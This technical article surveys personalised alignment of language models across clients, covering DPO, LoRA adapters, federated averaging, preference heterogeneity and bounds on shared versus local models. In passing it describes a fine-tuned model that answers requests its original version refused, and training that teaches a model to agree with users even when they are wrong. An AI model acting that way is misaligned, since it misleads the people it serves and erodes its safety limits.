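# Personalised alignment of language models across different clients: fitting each client without losing generality

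## Clients, preference training and three kinds of generalisation

Personalised alignment means adapting a language model so that its answers fit the preferences of a particular client, whether a person or an organisation. Ordinary alignment aims at what people want on the whole. Developers usually start with a model that already follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests, then adapt it to each client using that client's data. The hard part is fitting the model to the client without damaging what it could already do.

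Suppose a hospital and a law firm license the same assistant, and both ask it whether a person with epilepsy may drive for work. The hospital's clinicians pick the shorter of two answers, which states how long the patient must have gone without a seizure and when to refer. The lawyers pick the longer one, which covers the employer's duties and the exceptions to them. Each client wants a version that answers its own way without a page of instructions in every prompt. But the hospital may have only a few hundred such comparisons, most from one ward, and a model that fits those closely may do badly on questions from another ward. The firm's version may learn to add the caveats the lawyers prefer but get worse at adding up damages, or start to answer a request that the original assistant refused.

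### Clients and their data

The word "client" comes from federated learning, in which many parties train a model together while each keeps its own data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, used the word for phones and tablets coordinated by a central server. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, extended the term to whole organisations. There are typically 2 to 100 clients when they are organisations such as hospitals or banks, and up to ten billion when they are devices.

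Here a client is any party that has its own data and preferences and receives its own version of a model, or at least its own setting of one. The data need not stay with the client. If a company stores all its users' ratings centrally and trains a version for each user, those users are clients too.

Often, though, the data stay with the client. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, cite legal limits under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *FedPDPO*, add the example of preference records that companies collect from their users and may not share. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) notes that such records can be revealing, since a choice between two answers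 may reflect someone's culture or politics. Keeping the data with the client reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it. McMahan and colleagues point out that, in a simple model that only counts words, the update a phone sends back can show exactly which words its owner typed.

The main reason to train on clients' data together is that each client has so little of it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that one user's interactions are frequently too few for any meaningful learning. Pooling what clients have in common is the obvious remedy, but most of the problems arise from this pooling.

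### From preference pairs to a trained model

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt and two responses, with a mark on the one that the client prefers. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. To turn comparisons into something a model can learn from, researchers usually assume that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two scores sets the odds of the choice. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

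$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

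A reward model is a neural network that estimates the hidden score. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ so as to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above its rival.

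A score by itself answers no questions, so a second stage trains the language model to write responses that score highly. The usual method is reinforcement learning: the model writes, the reward model scores, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

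Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, the aligned model from which training starts. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

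They also found a way to skip the reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the results sum to one. Turn that equation around and the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two responses to one prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

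$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, giving the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

A small $\beta$ lets a client's model move far from its reference. At the start of training the two are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of about 0.69. For the formula to give the preferred response a 90% chance of winning, the model's odds of producing it rather than the other response must be $9^{1/\beta}$ times the reference's. With $\beta = 0.5$ that factor is 81. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 3.5 billion, but spread over a few hundred words this is a modest change at each one.

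DPO imposes its KL constraint implicitly, through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, and has no separate KL term. The loss computes the ratios of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's only on the responses in the client's own pairs, so the constraint is weaker than the derivation suggests.

### Adapters and averages

Giving every client a full copy of a large model would cost too much, so a common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each weight matrix $W_0$, add to it a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and train only $B$ and $A$. If $W_0$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Jiang and Sarkar calculate that for a $768 \times 768$ matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 12,288 parameters,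 about 2% of the 589,824 in the full matrix.

$B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. Switching clients means subtracting one client's product and adding the other's. Hu and colleagues report that an adapter for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, takes 35 megabytes to store, while the full model takes 350 gigabytes. Storing a hundred adapted versions therefore takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

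Adapters make many versions affordable. They don't, by themselves, let one client learn from another. For that the basic tool is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues introduced. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each of these clients splits its data into small batches and runs gradient descent on them, often for several passes, starting from the parameters it received.
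3. Each client sends its new parameters back. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages what came back, giving each client a weight equal to its share of the training examples, and the average opens the next round.

Suppose the hospital has 3,000 pairs and the law firm has 1,000. If the hospital's training moves a parameter to 0.8 and the firm's moves it to 0.4, the server sets it to the weighted average, 0.7. Avent and colleagues estimate that a model trained on phones needs 500 to 10,000 such rounds. The common starting point in step 1 matters because averaging two networks that started from different parameters can produce an arbitrarily bad model.

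Methods differ in what the clients train in step 2. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has them train a reward model, while Jiang and Sarkar run DPO directly on the language model. In Zhu and colleagues' method, clients send only LoRA adapters to the server, which averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately. This greatly reduces traffic but introduces a small error, because the product of the two averages generally differs from the average of the products.

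### Different questions, or different answers

FedAvg produces one shared model. Whether one model can serve everybody depends on how the clients differ.

The hospital asks mostly about drugs and the firm mostly about contracts. If both would judge any given pair of answers alike, they differ only in their prompts or topics, and a single model can in principle be right for both, though this may take more data or a larger network. Avent and colleagues describe this as a case where the inputs vary across clients but the rule from input to label stays the same, and they consider a single global model a reasonable goal for it. They write that some form of personalisation may be essential when the same input carries different labels for different clients.

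In preference data, that second case is preference heterogeneity, in which clients give opposite labels to the same pair of responses. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What happens after death?" A non-religious reader prefers an answer about brain activity and organ function, while a Christian reader prefers one from scripture. More data cannot settle which response is better, because the two readers want different things.

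Suppose a share $q$ of the clients prefer response $a$, the rest prefer $b$, and each client provides one label. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, training then drives a shared reward model towards $\sigma(\text{gap}) = q$. When the clients split evenly, the gap goes to zero and the model ranks neither response above the other. When they split 70 to 30, the gap settles at about 0.85 and the model ranks the majority's choice higher, which is the wrong order for 30% of clients. More data only makes the estimate of the 70% share more precise. This is why *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) concludes that a single language model cannot satisfy all clients when their preferences differ.

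That conclusion applies to a model that has no information about who is asking. Xie and colleagues write the reward as $r(x,y,u)$, with the user $u$ as a third input, which removes the contradiction because the two readers no longer give opposite labels to the same input. One network can represent both preferences if its input identifies the client.

It can be hard to tell which kind of difference a dataset contains. Real datasets probably mix the two, and clients with different topics seldom label the same pair, so their data may never show directly whether they disagree. A single pair of conflicting labels is also weak evidence, because under Bradley-Terry a client who prefers $a$ with a probability of 60% will still pick $b$ 40% of the time. Establishing real disagreement takes repeated choices, with one client leaning towards $a$ and the other towards $b$.

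### What "generalisation" can mean

A model generalises if it does well on cases that weren't in its training data. With many clients, generalising could mean at least three things.

Own-client generalisation is performance on new prompts from the client for which the model was adapted, such as how well the hospital's version answers the hospital's questions next month. Cross-client generalisation is performance on other clients, including those that took no part in training. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) formalised both for a shared model in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* Their out-of-sample gap is the expected loss on new data from the participating clients, minus the loss on those clients' training data. Their participation gap is the expected loss over the whole population of clients, minus the expected loss on new data from the participants. If every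 client drew its data from the same distribution and carried the same weight, the participation gap would be zero. To measure both gaps, a tester has to hold back some clients entirely and some data from each of the rest.

Personalisation complicates the second idea because there are two ways to test it. The first is to run the hospital's version on the law firm's questions. The second is to let a new client adapt the common starting point to its own data and then test the result, which Yuan and colleagues suggest for models that clients fine-tune. In the first test, a poor score on the firm's pairs is a defect if the hospital and the firm merely ask about different things, but the hospital's version should score poorly if the two clients disagree about the same answers.

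The third meaning is general ability, which covers the reasoning, factual accuracy and safety that every client's version should keep. Guan and colleagues treat helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as limits that no client's preferences can override. The personalisation tax is the general ability a model loses when it is adapted to one client.

The three kinds of generalisation can easily move in different directions. The hospital's clinicians keep choosing the shorter answer, so suppose that training teaches the hospital's version of the model that shorter is better. This rule mostly holds on the hospital's new questions, and own-client generalisation rises. It fails on the law firm's questions, because the lawyers want the exceptions spelled out. The model also gets a dosage calculation wrong because it skips the several lines of working the calculation needs. Pulling the hospital's version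 back towards the average of all clients might repair both failures, but would probably undo some of the gain on the hospital's own questions.

Overfitting is narrower, and here it means only a gain on a client's training pairs that does not carry over to new pairs from the same client. If the clinicians who supplied the comparisons happened to prefer answers that mention one particular drug, the model may learn to mention that drug, which raises its accuracy on the training pairs without helping the hospital. What the model learned about short answers was not overfitting, because it carried over to the hospital's new questions and caused harm elsewhere.

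### The common objective

Nearly all the methods for personalised alignment fit one template. There are $N$ clients; client $i$ has a loss $L_i$ on its own preference pairs, DPO's for example, and receives a model with parameters $\theta_i$. The aim is

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, L_i(\theta_i) \quad \text{subject to some tie between } \theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$$

Zhu and colleagues write the sum in this form and set the weight $p_i$ to the client's share of all the data. This favours large clients. If the only two clients are a firm with 1,000 pairs and a hospital with 9,000, the firm gets a weight of one tenth. Weighting all clients equally is just as legitimate.

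Without a tie between the $\theta_i$, the sum separates into $N$ independent problems, so each client trains alone on its few hundred pairs and the weights make no difference. The tightest possible tie sets all the $\theta_i$ equal, which recovers the single shared model of McMahan and colleagues.

The methods differ in how they fit each client without losing generality. Some penalise each client's model for moving away from a common reference. Others share one block of parameters across clients and keep another private, or give similar clients a common model or starting point. A single network can also serve all clients if it takes as input a short vector describing each one. Some methods leave the weights unchanged and adapt to each client through the prompt or the decoding procedure.

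The sum includes only the clients' own training pairs, whatever the tie. It can fall even when the models respond badly to new prompts. It also has no term for general ability, so a method can protect reasoning or safety only through the tie or through data the clients didn't supply.

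## When a shared, a separate or an intermediate model serves a client best

How much the clients' models should share depends mainly on how far apart the clients' preferences are and how many comparisons each client can supply. Opposite preferences are a reason to avoid a shared model, but separate models are harder to justify when data are scarce. Small numerical examples show both effects, and most of the theory extends them to richer models.

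### Two groups that want opposite things

For example, a prompt might have a short answer $a$, which hospitals choose with a probability of 0.9, and a long answer $b$, which law firms choose with a probability of 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a choice probability $p$ corresponds to a reward margin of $\log(p/(1-p))$, so the true margin of $a$ over $b$ is +2.20 for hospitals and −2.20 for law firms.

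We now train one reward model on everybody's labels, with no record of who gave which. If the groups are equal in size, $a$ wins $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ of the comparisons and the shared margin is zero. If hospitals make up 70% of the clients, $a$ wins $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$ of the comparisons. The margin is then $\log(0.66/0.34)$, which is also about 0.66.

A model that picks the higher-scoring answer now always picks $a$. Hospitals agree with it 90% of the time and law firms 10% of the time, whereas separate models would reach 90% agreement for both. The law firms would do better with no training, because their average loss is 1.01 under the shared margin and 0.69 under a model that gives every pair even odds.

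With DPO and $\beta = 0.1$, even a modest preference probability of 0.66 for the short answer multiplies the model's odds of writing it rather than the long one by $(0.66/0.34)^{10}$, or about 760. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* describes the same conflict between clients who prefer helpful answers and clients who prefer harmless ones.

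### What one model can learn from mixed annotators

Sometimes a developer needs a single model for all clients, perhaps because the developer doesn't know who is asking, or because some standard of truth or safety should hold for everyone. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, work out how well such a model can do when different groups of annotators have different rewards.

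Shirali and colleagues start with what the model should maximise. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves that group's choices unchanged, but it can change which answer is best under a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off group". They prove that, under weak regularity conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem, and they take the average over users as the natural choice. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) offer a family of rules that runs from the average to the worst-off person's reward (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). But every rule in that family except the average needs a common zero point for different people's rewards, which comparisons alone can't supply.

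Ordinary DPO doesn't maximise average reward. In the 70/30 example, the average margin is $0.7 \times 2.20 - 0.3 \times 2.20 = 0.88$, while the pooled labels give 0.66, which is smaller but has the same sign. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, even the sign is wrong. There, 90% of users slightly prefer response $y_2$ to $y_1$, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, but the other 10% find $y_2$ offensive and give it −10, against 0.5 for $y_1$. The average reward is −0.1 for $y_2$ and 0.5 for $y_1$, but DPO favours $y_2$ because it wins 56% of the comparisons.

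Research has shown that, with enough data, DPO favours responses in the order of their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. Here it is the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset. DPO can therefore favour mediocre responses. Suppose one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones and a third mildly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks them first because they narrowly win the comparisons.

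The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues checked this on 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, using rewards they estimated from the answers. Changing the mix of alternatives could reorder the options in 306 questions and change the top option in 136.

A better algorithm cannot recover the average from anonymous labels either. The 56% could come from the population just described, in which a tenth of the users are deeply offended, or from one in which everybody has the same slight preference for $y_2$. The labels would look identical, but the average reward favours $y_1$ in the first population and $y_2$ in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, with at least two groups and two responses, no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average reward without some information about the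 annotators.

A little information helps. If the dataset marks which two labels came from the same person, a learner can see how often people agree with themselves. In the 70/30 example, a person who judges the pair twice picks $a$ both times with a probability of $0.7 \times 0.81 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.57$. If everyone shared the same 66% preference, the figure would be $0.66^2$, or 0.44. From such pairs Shirali and colleagues estimate how much the margin varies across users, then use that variance to correct DPO's formula for the probability of a choice:

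$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u)$$

Here $\Delta_u$ is user $u$'s margin and $\bar\Delta$ is the average margin. Ordinary DPO keeps only the $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$ term. The corrected version is still an approximation and is least accurate when preferences vary widely.

The best single model can be learned exactly if every group labels every pair, but this can mean discarding most of the pairs. When all groups agree on a pair, the odds that they chose $y_2$ rather than $y_1$ are $\exp(\sum_u \Delta_u)$. This is the sum needed to learn the best single model, so a version of DPO that uses only unanimous pairs converges to that model. With more than three groups, any loss that trains the model directly on the labels and converges to the right answer must discard the pairs on which groups disagree. If there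 are four equal groups, two preferring each response, and each group chooses its preferred response 90% of the time, all four agree on only 1.6% of the labelled pairs.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-pairs loss on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with three simulated groups that wanted long, short or medium-length text. The trained model's ranking matched the average reward on 71.7% of test cases, against 67.4% for ordinary DPO. However, the method's main drawback did not arise in this test, because the simulation redrew the groups' choices for each pair until they agreed.

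They suggest instead training a separate reward model for each group, averaging the scores, relabelling the data and running DPO on the result. This uses all the data and still converges to the right answer. So a developer who wants only one model may have to personalise the reward models first, which is feasible only if each group has enough data of its own.

### Too few comparisons

Suppose now that clients differ only slightly. Each client has a true value, for instance its reward margin for short answers over long ones, and these values vary around a known mean with variance $T = 0.04$. A client's own $n$ comparisons give an estimate whose error has variance $S/n$, with $S = 1$. A separate model uses only that estimate, so its expected squared error is $S/n$. A shared model uses only the mean, so its error is $T$. An intermediate model puts weight $w$ on the local estimate and $1-w$ on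 the mean, and its error is

$$w^2\,\frac{S}{n} + (1-w)^2\,T$$

The error is smallest at

$$w^* = \frac{T}{T + S/n}, \qquad \text{where it equals} \qquad \frac{T \cdot S/n}{T + S/n}$$

| Comparisons per client | Error, separate | Error, shared | Best weight on local data | Error, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.0024 |

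A client with 10 comparisons should rely mostly on other clients' data, while one with 400 can nearly ignore it. The shared and separate models have equal error at $n = S/T = 25$ comparisons. Mixing them helps most at that point, where it halves the error. At 400 comparisons, mixing reduces the error by only 6% compared with the separate model.

The weight has to change with the amount of data. Fixing it at 0.5 would give the client with 400 comparisons an error of about 0.011, more than four times what it would get by training alone. A quadratic penalty of strength $S/T$ on distance from the mean produces the right weight for every $n$. The mean may also be a good starting point for training a client's model, even when it would make a poor final model.

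$S = 1$ is a round figure for the noise per comparison. For Bradley-Terry labels the noise is roughly $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 when the client is nearly indifferent, and this moves the break-even point to 100 comparisons. For equal groups of hospitals and law firms, margins of ±2.20 give $T = 4.8$ around a mean of zero, and the noise is about 11 per comparison, so training on each client's data alone is better after two or three comparisons. The noise formula is crude for such small samples, but strong disagreement between clients clearly justifies a separate model after far fewer comparisons than mild disagreement does.

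Each of these comparisons is for one quantity to be learned, but a client has many. If a hospital's 400 pairs cover 40 unrelated kinds of question, it has about ten pairs for each, so the top row of the table applies.

### When one of the extremes is close to the best possible

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, prove a general version of this comparison for whole models. They measure each client's excess risk, which is its expected loss on new data from its own distribution minus the lowest loss that any parameters could reach there. They measure disagreement by $R^2$, the average squared distance between each client's best parameters and the mean of those parameters over all clients. For $N$ clients with $n$ examples each, and ignoring everything except sample sizes and $R$, their results are:

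- FedAvg, which trains one shared model, has an excess risk of at most $\frac{1}{Nn} + R^2$.
- Purely local training has an excess risk of at most $\frac{1}{n}$, whatever $R$ is.
- In the worst case no method can do better than $\min\left(\frac{1}{n}, R^2\right) + \frac{1}{Nn}$.

FedAvg matches the lower limit when $R^2$ is below $1/n$, and local training matches it when $R^2$ is above $1/n$. One of the two is therefore always minimax optimal, meaning that no method can improve on its worst-case risk by more than a constant factor.

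The constant factor matters, though. In the table, mixing halved the error at 25 comparisons, but a theorem of this kind ignores a factor of two. Chen and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that the two simple methods are enough in practice, and recommend them as a starting point.

Their result suggests training both ways, testing both models on held-out data and keeping the better one, which doesn't require knowing $R$. Preference pairs suit this because they come with labels. But the clients with the least data, who have the most to lose from a wrong choice, get the least reliable test. With 50 pairs to spare for testing, a client measures accuracy with a standard error of about six percentage points, so it can catch a large mistake but often can't tell which of two decent models is better.

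The assumptions are fairly strong. The loss must be bounded, smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single minimum). Logistic regression can satisfy this, but a neural network generally doesn't. The lower limit also requires clients to have similar amounts of data.

A small average distance can also hide a minority of clients whom a shared model serves badly. Suppose 95 of 100 clients want the same parameters and the other 5 want parameters at a distance of 1. Then $R^2$ is about 0.05. With ten examples per client, $1/n$ is 0.1, so one shared model is better on average. But those five clients lie at a squared distance of about 0.9 from the mean and would do much better with separate models. Chen and colleagues' bounds for individual clients hold only if every client lies within $R$ of the mean, which raises $R^2$ to about 0.9 in this example.

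Chen and colleagues also analyse FedProx, which lets each client have its own parameters but penalises their squared distance from a shared set. For moderate disagreement, the bound they prove is of order $R/\sqrt{n}$, while the lower limit is of order $R^2$. With $R = 0.1$ and $n = 25$, these are 0.02 and 0.01. They have therefore not proved the expected result, that FedProx matches the better extreme everywhere, but they suspect that the gap comes from their proof and conjecture that FedProx is optimal.

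### Shared features and a few private numbers

Chen and colleagues treat all the parameters alike. Clients who disagree about answers may still notice the same things about them, such as length, caveats and tone, and differ only in how much they value each. Park and colleagues build this into the reward:

$$r_i(x,y) = \langle \psi(x,y),\, \theta_i \rangle$$

The function $\psi$, learned from all clients' data, turns a prompt and response into $k$ features. The vector $\theta_i$ holds client $i$'s private weight for each feature. A hospital and a law firm could put opposite weights on caveats while data from both help $\psi$ learn to recognise them.

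Park and colleagues bound how far a client's model falls short of the best one for that client, as measured by the client's true reward. Without constants and minor terms, the shortfall is at most about

$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{k \log M}{N n} + \frac{k}{n}}$$

where $\log M$ measures the size of the family of reward models under consideration. The first term is the cost of learning the features. The total number of comparisons divides it, so more clients usually make it smaller. The second term is the cost of learning the client's own weights, and only the client's own data reduce it.

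If $\psi$ is a linear map from $d$ raw features to $k$, then $\log M$ grows with $dk + Nk$ when clients share $\psi$, and with $Nd$ when each client learns its own weights on all the raw features. For $d = 4{,}096$, $k = 10$ and $N = 1{,}000$ clients, $dk + Nk$ is about 51,000 and $Nd$ is about 4.1 million, roughly 80 times as large.

However, Park and colleagues also prove that no method can reduce the worst-case shortfall below the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, no matter how many clients take part. Halving this bound requires four times as many comparisons from the client itself. A client that arrives after training can freeze $\psi$ and fit only its own $k$ weights, with a guarantee of nearly the same form. *LoRe* (2025) uses this design for language models.

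Three conditions have to hold. Every client's true reward must be some weighting of the shared features. The clients' weights must be diverse enough to cover all $k$ directions, because if no client cared about tone, the comparisons would contain no information about it. The factor $C$ must be moderate, and it grows when the training pairs contain little information about the kind of responses the best model would write.

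Park and colleagues also consider a coarser compromise, with one reward model for each of $K$ groups of clients. Using more groups reduces bias, because the clients in each group are more alike, but increases variance, because each group has less data. Their bound for this method shrinks more slowly with $n$ than the bound for individual weights, partly because the algorithm must also work out which clients belong to which group.

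The more recent *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) argues that the diversity condition is both necessary and sufficient for the fastest possible learning. It also narrows the condition, so that clients' weights need to span only the directions in which a change would alter the best response. If they do, a simple learner that keeps refitting and acting on its current estimate has bounded regret, meaning its total shortfall stays finite however long it runs. Otherwise, the total shortfall of any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Logarithmic growth is slow, so a lack of diversity need not be a serious problem.

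Kang's fast rates depend on the strong assumption that, for every client and prompt, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed amount. Under this assumption, the learner stops making mistakes once its estimates are good enough to identify the best response. Many real responses are nearly tied, so such fast rates shouldn't be expected for them. Kang offers the theory partly to explain why personalised methods beat shared baselines in some experiments, while the shared baselines did as well or better in others.

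In practice, clients' rewards may not fit a common set of features exactly. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops that requirement. In its method, all clients share one of the two matrices of a LoRA adapter and keep the other private, and the guarantee then includes a bias term related to how diverse the clients' preferences are. Diversity therefore adds error here, although it helps in Park and colleagues' bound. The two results are probably compatible, because differences along directions that clients share help a learner find those directions, while differences outside them cause error that the shared matrix can't remove. The measured benefit was small. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the method predicted 74.65% of preferences correctly with Llama-3 8B, against 73.25% for the best earlier method.

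Kim and Lee (2026), in *Personalized Federated Learning for Gradient Alignment*, approach scarce data through PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error on new data according to how far training moves from a distribution fixed beforehand. They treat the shared model as a starting belief, and a client needs evidence for each move away from it. The same reasoning underlies the weight $w^*$, here in a form that applies to neural networks. The guarantees require a bounded loss and smooth risk, and they concern prediction in general, not preference pairs specifically.

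### Where the bounds stop applying

Every rule for choosing between the extremes requires the distance between clients. In the small example, $T$ was given. In practice, someone has to estimate it from the same scarce comparisons, and Chen and colleagues leave estimating $R$ as an open problem when a model's quality is hard to evaluate.

Their distance is also measured between parameters, which for a large model may have little to do with preferences. Doubling one matrix of a LoRA adapter and halving the other changes the parameters a lot but leaves every answer the same. This can't happen when losses are strongly convex, but it can in language models, which is one reason to be careful about applying the threshold to them.

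A single distance $T$ is too coarse. The hospital and the law firm presumably agree on what 15% of 80 milligrams is but disagree on how long an answer should be. $T$ is therefore close to zero for arithmetic, where the client should use everything the others know, and large for length, where it should rely on its own data. Any single weight for the whole model will be wrong for either arithmetic or length. Park and colleagues' split into common features and private weights handles this better, provided that the right features exist and the data are varied enough to find them.

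The most serious gap is that none of these bounds covers general ability. Chen and colleagues measure loss on new data from the client's distribution, while Park and colleagues, like Kang, measure the client's reward on the prompts in their setup. If none of the hospital's pairs involves arithmetic, two versions of its model that differ only in whether they can still add will have the same error in all these bounds. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind or choosing a better weight won't distinguish them.

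## What training for one client can damage elsewhere

Training on a hospital's preference pairs can change how well its model calculates a dose, even if the pairs contain no arithmetic. A language model uses many of the same weights for arithmetic as for choosing between a short answer and a long one. Gradient descent adjusts those weights to reduce the loss on the client's data, and that loss doesn't measure how the changes affect other tasks.

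### How one client's update reaches other behaviour

Let $\delta$ be the change that a client's training makes to the parameters $\theta$ of the reference model. Let $L_{\text{gen}}$ be the loss on some general behaviour that the client's data don't cover, such as arithmetic or refusing dangerous requests. For a small change,

$$L_{\text{gen}}(\theta+\delta) \approx L_{\text{gen}}(\theta) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

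Here $g$ is the gradient of the general loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes its curvature in each direction. The term $g^\top\delta$ measures direct conflict, and is positive when the client's update goes in a direction that raises the general loss. The reference model has already been trained on general behaviour, so $g$ is usually small there and the curvature term matters more. Near a minimum, moving in almost any direction raises the loss. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a step of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the general loss in the first direction and 0.005 in the second. So an update that has nothing to do with arithmetic can still damage it if the update is large or happens to go in a direction of high curvature.

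Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network that trains on a new task gets worse at an old one because the training data no longer includes examples of the old task to correct its errors. With a few arithmetic problems among the hospital's pairs, training would at least penalise the loss of that skill.

Sometimes, though, the client's preferences themselves conflict with a general standard. If the law firm's partners keep choosing answers that agree with their view of a case, training on those choices teaches the model to agree with them even when they are wrong. Adding general examples doesn't resolve this, because the two sets of data contain different answers to similar questions, and someone still has to decide which should take priority.

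### Eight methods on three datasets

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of the personalisation tax. It compares eight ways of predicting which of two responses a user prefers, mostly with reward models built on Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. The three simplest are an existing reward model with no further training, a pooled model trained on everyone's labels, and a separate model for each user. A "conditional" model receives the user's ID in the prompt. Personalized RM learns a vector for each user together with preferences common to all. Variational Preference Learning and Group Preference Optimization (GPO) infer a user's tastes from example comparisons. The last approach retrieves a user's three most relevant past comparisons and gives them to a language model.

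The datasets differ greatly in how much their users disagree:

| Dataset | Who supplies the labels | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | Each user's agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with opposed tastes | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Human annotators judging summaries | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
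| Personal-LLM | Eight existing reward models acting as users | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

On the stricter measure, TL;DR has more disagreement than Personal-LLM, partly because it has fewer users. Two dissenters out of five pass the 30% threshold, while two out of eight don't. Unlike TL;DR, Personal-LLM also has a user who agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs, which the averages don't show.

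How much a personalised model can gain depends on more than how much users disagree. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a non-personalised reward model's accuracy and the consistency of each user's own choices, because no model can predict a person's choices better than that person repeats them. The simulated users are perfectly consistent, so the room is 51 percentage points on P-SOUPS, where the non-personalised model reached 49% accuracy, and 26 points on Personal-LLM, where it reached 74%.

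The ceiling for TL;DR is unknown, though Dong and colleagues think human consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%. The pooled model's 64% would then also leave a gap of about 26 points. Most of this gap probably reflects how hard it is to predict even what the annotators have in common. A perfect predictor of the majority vote would already match each annotator on 81–87% of pairs, leaving at most 9 points to gain from personalisation.

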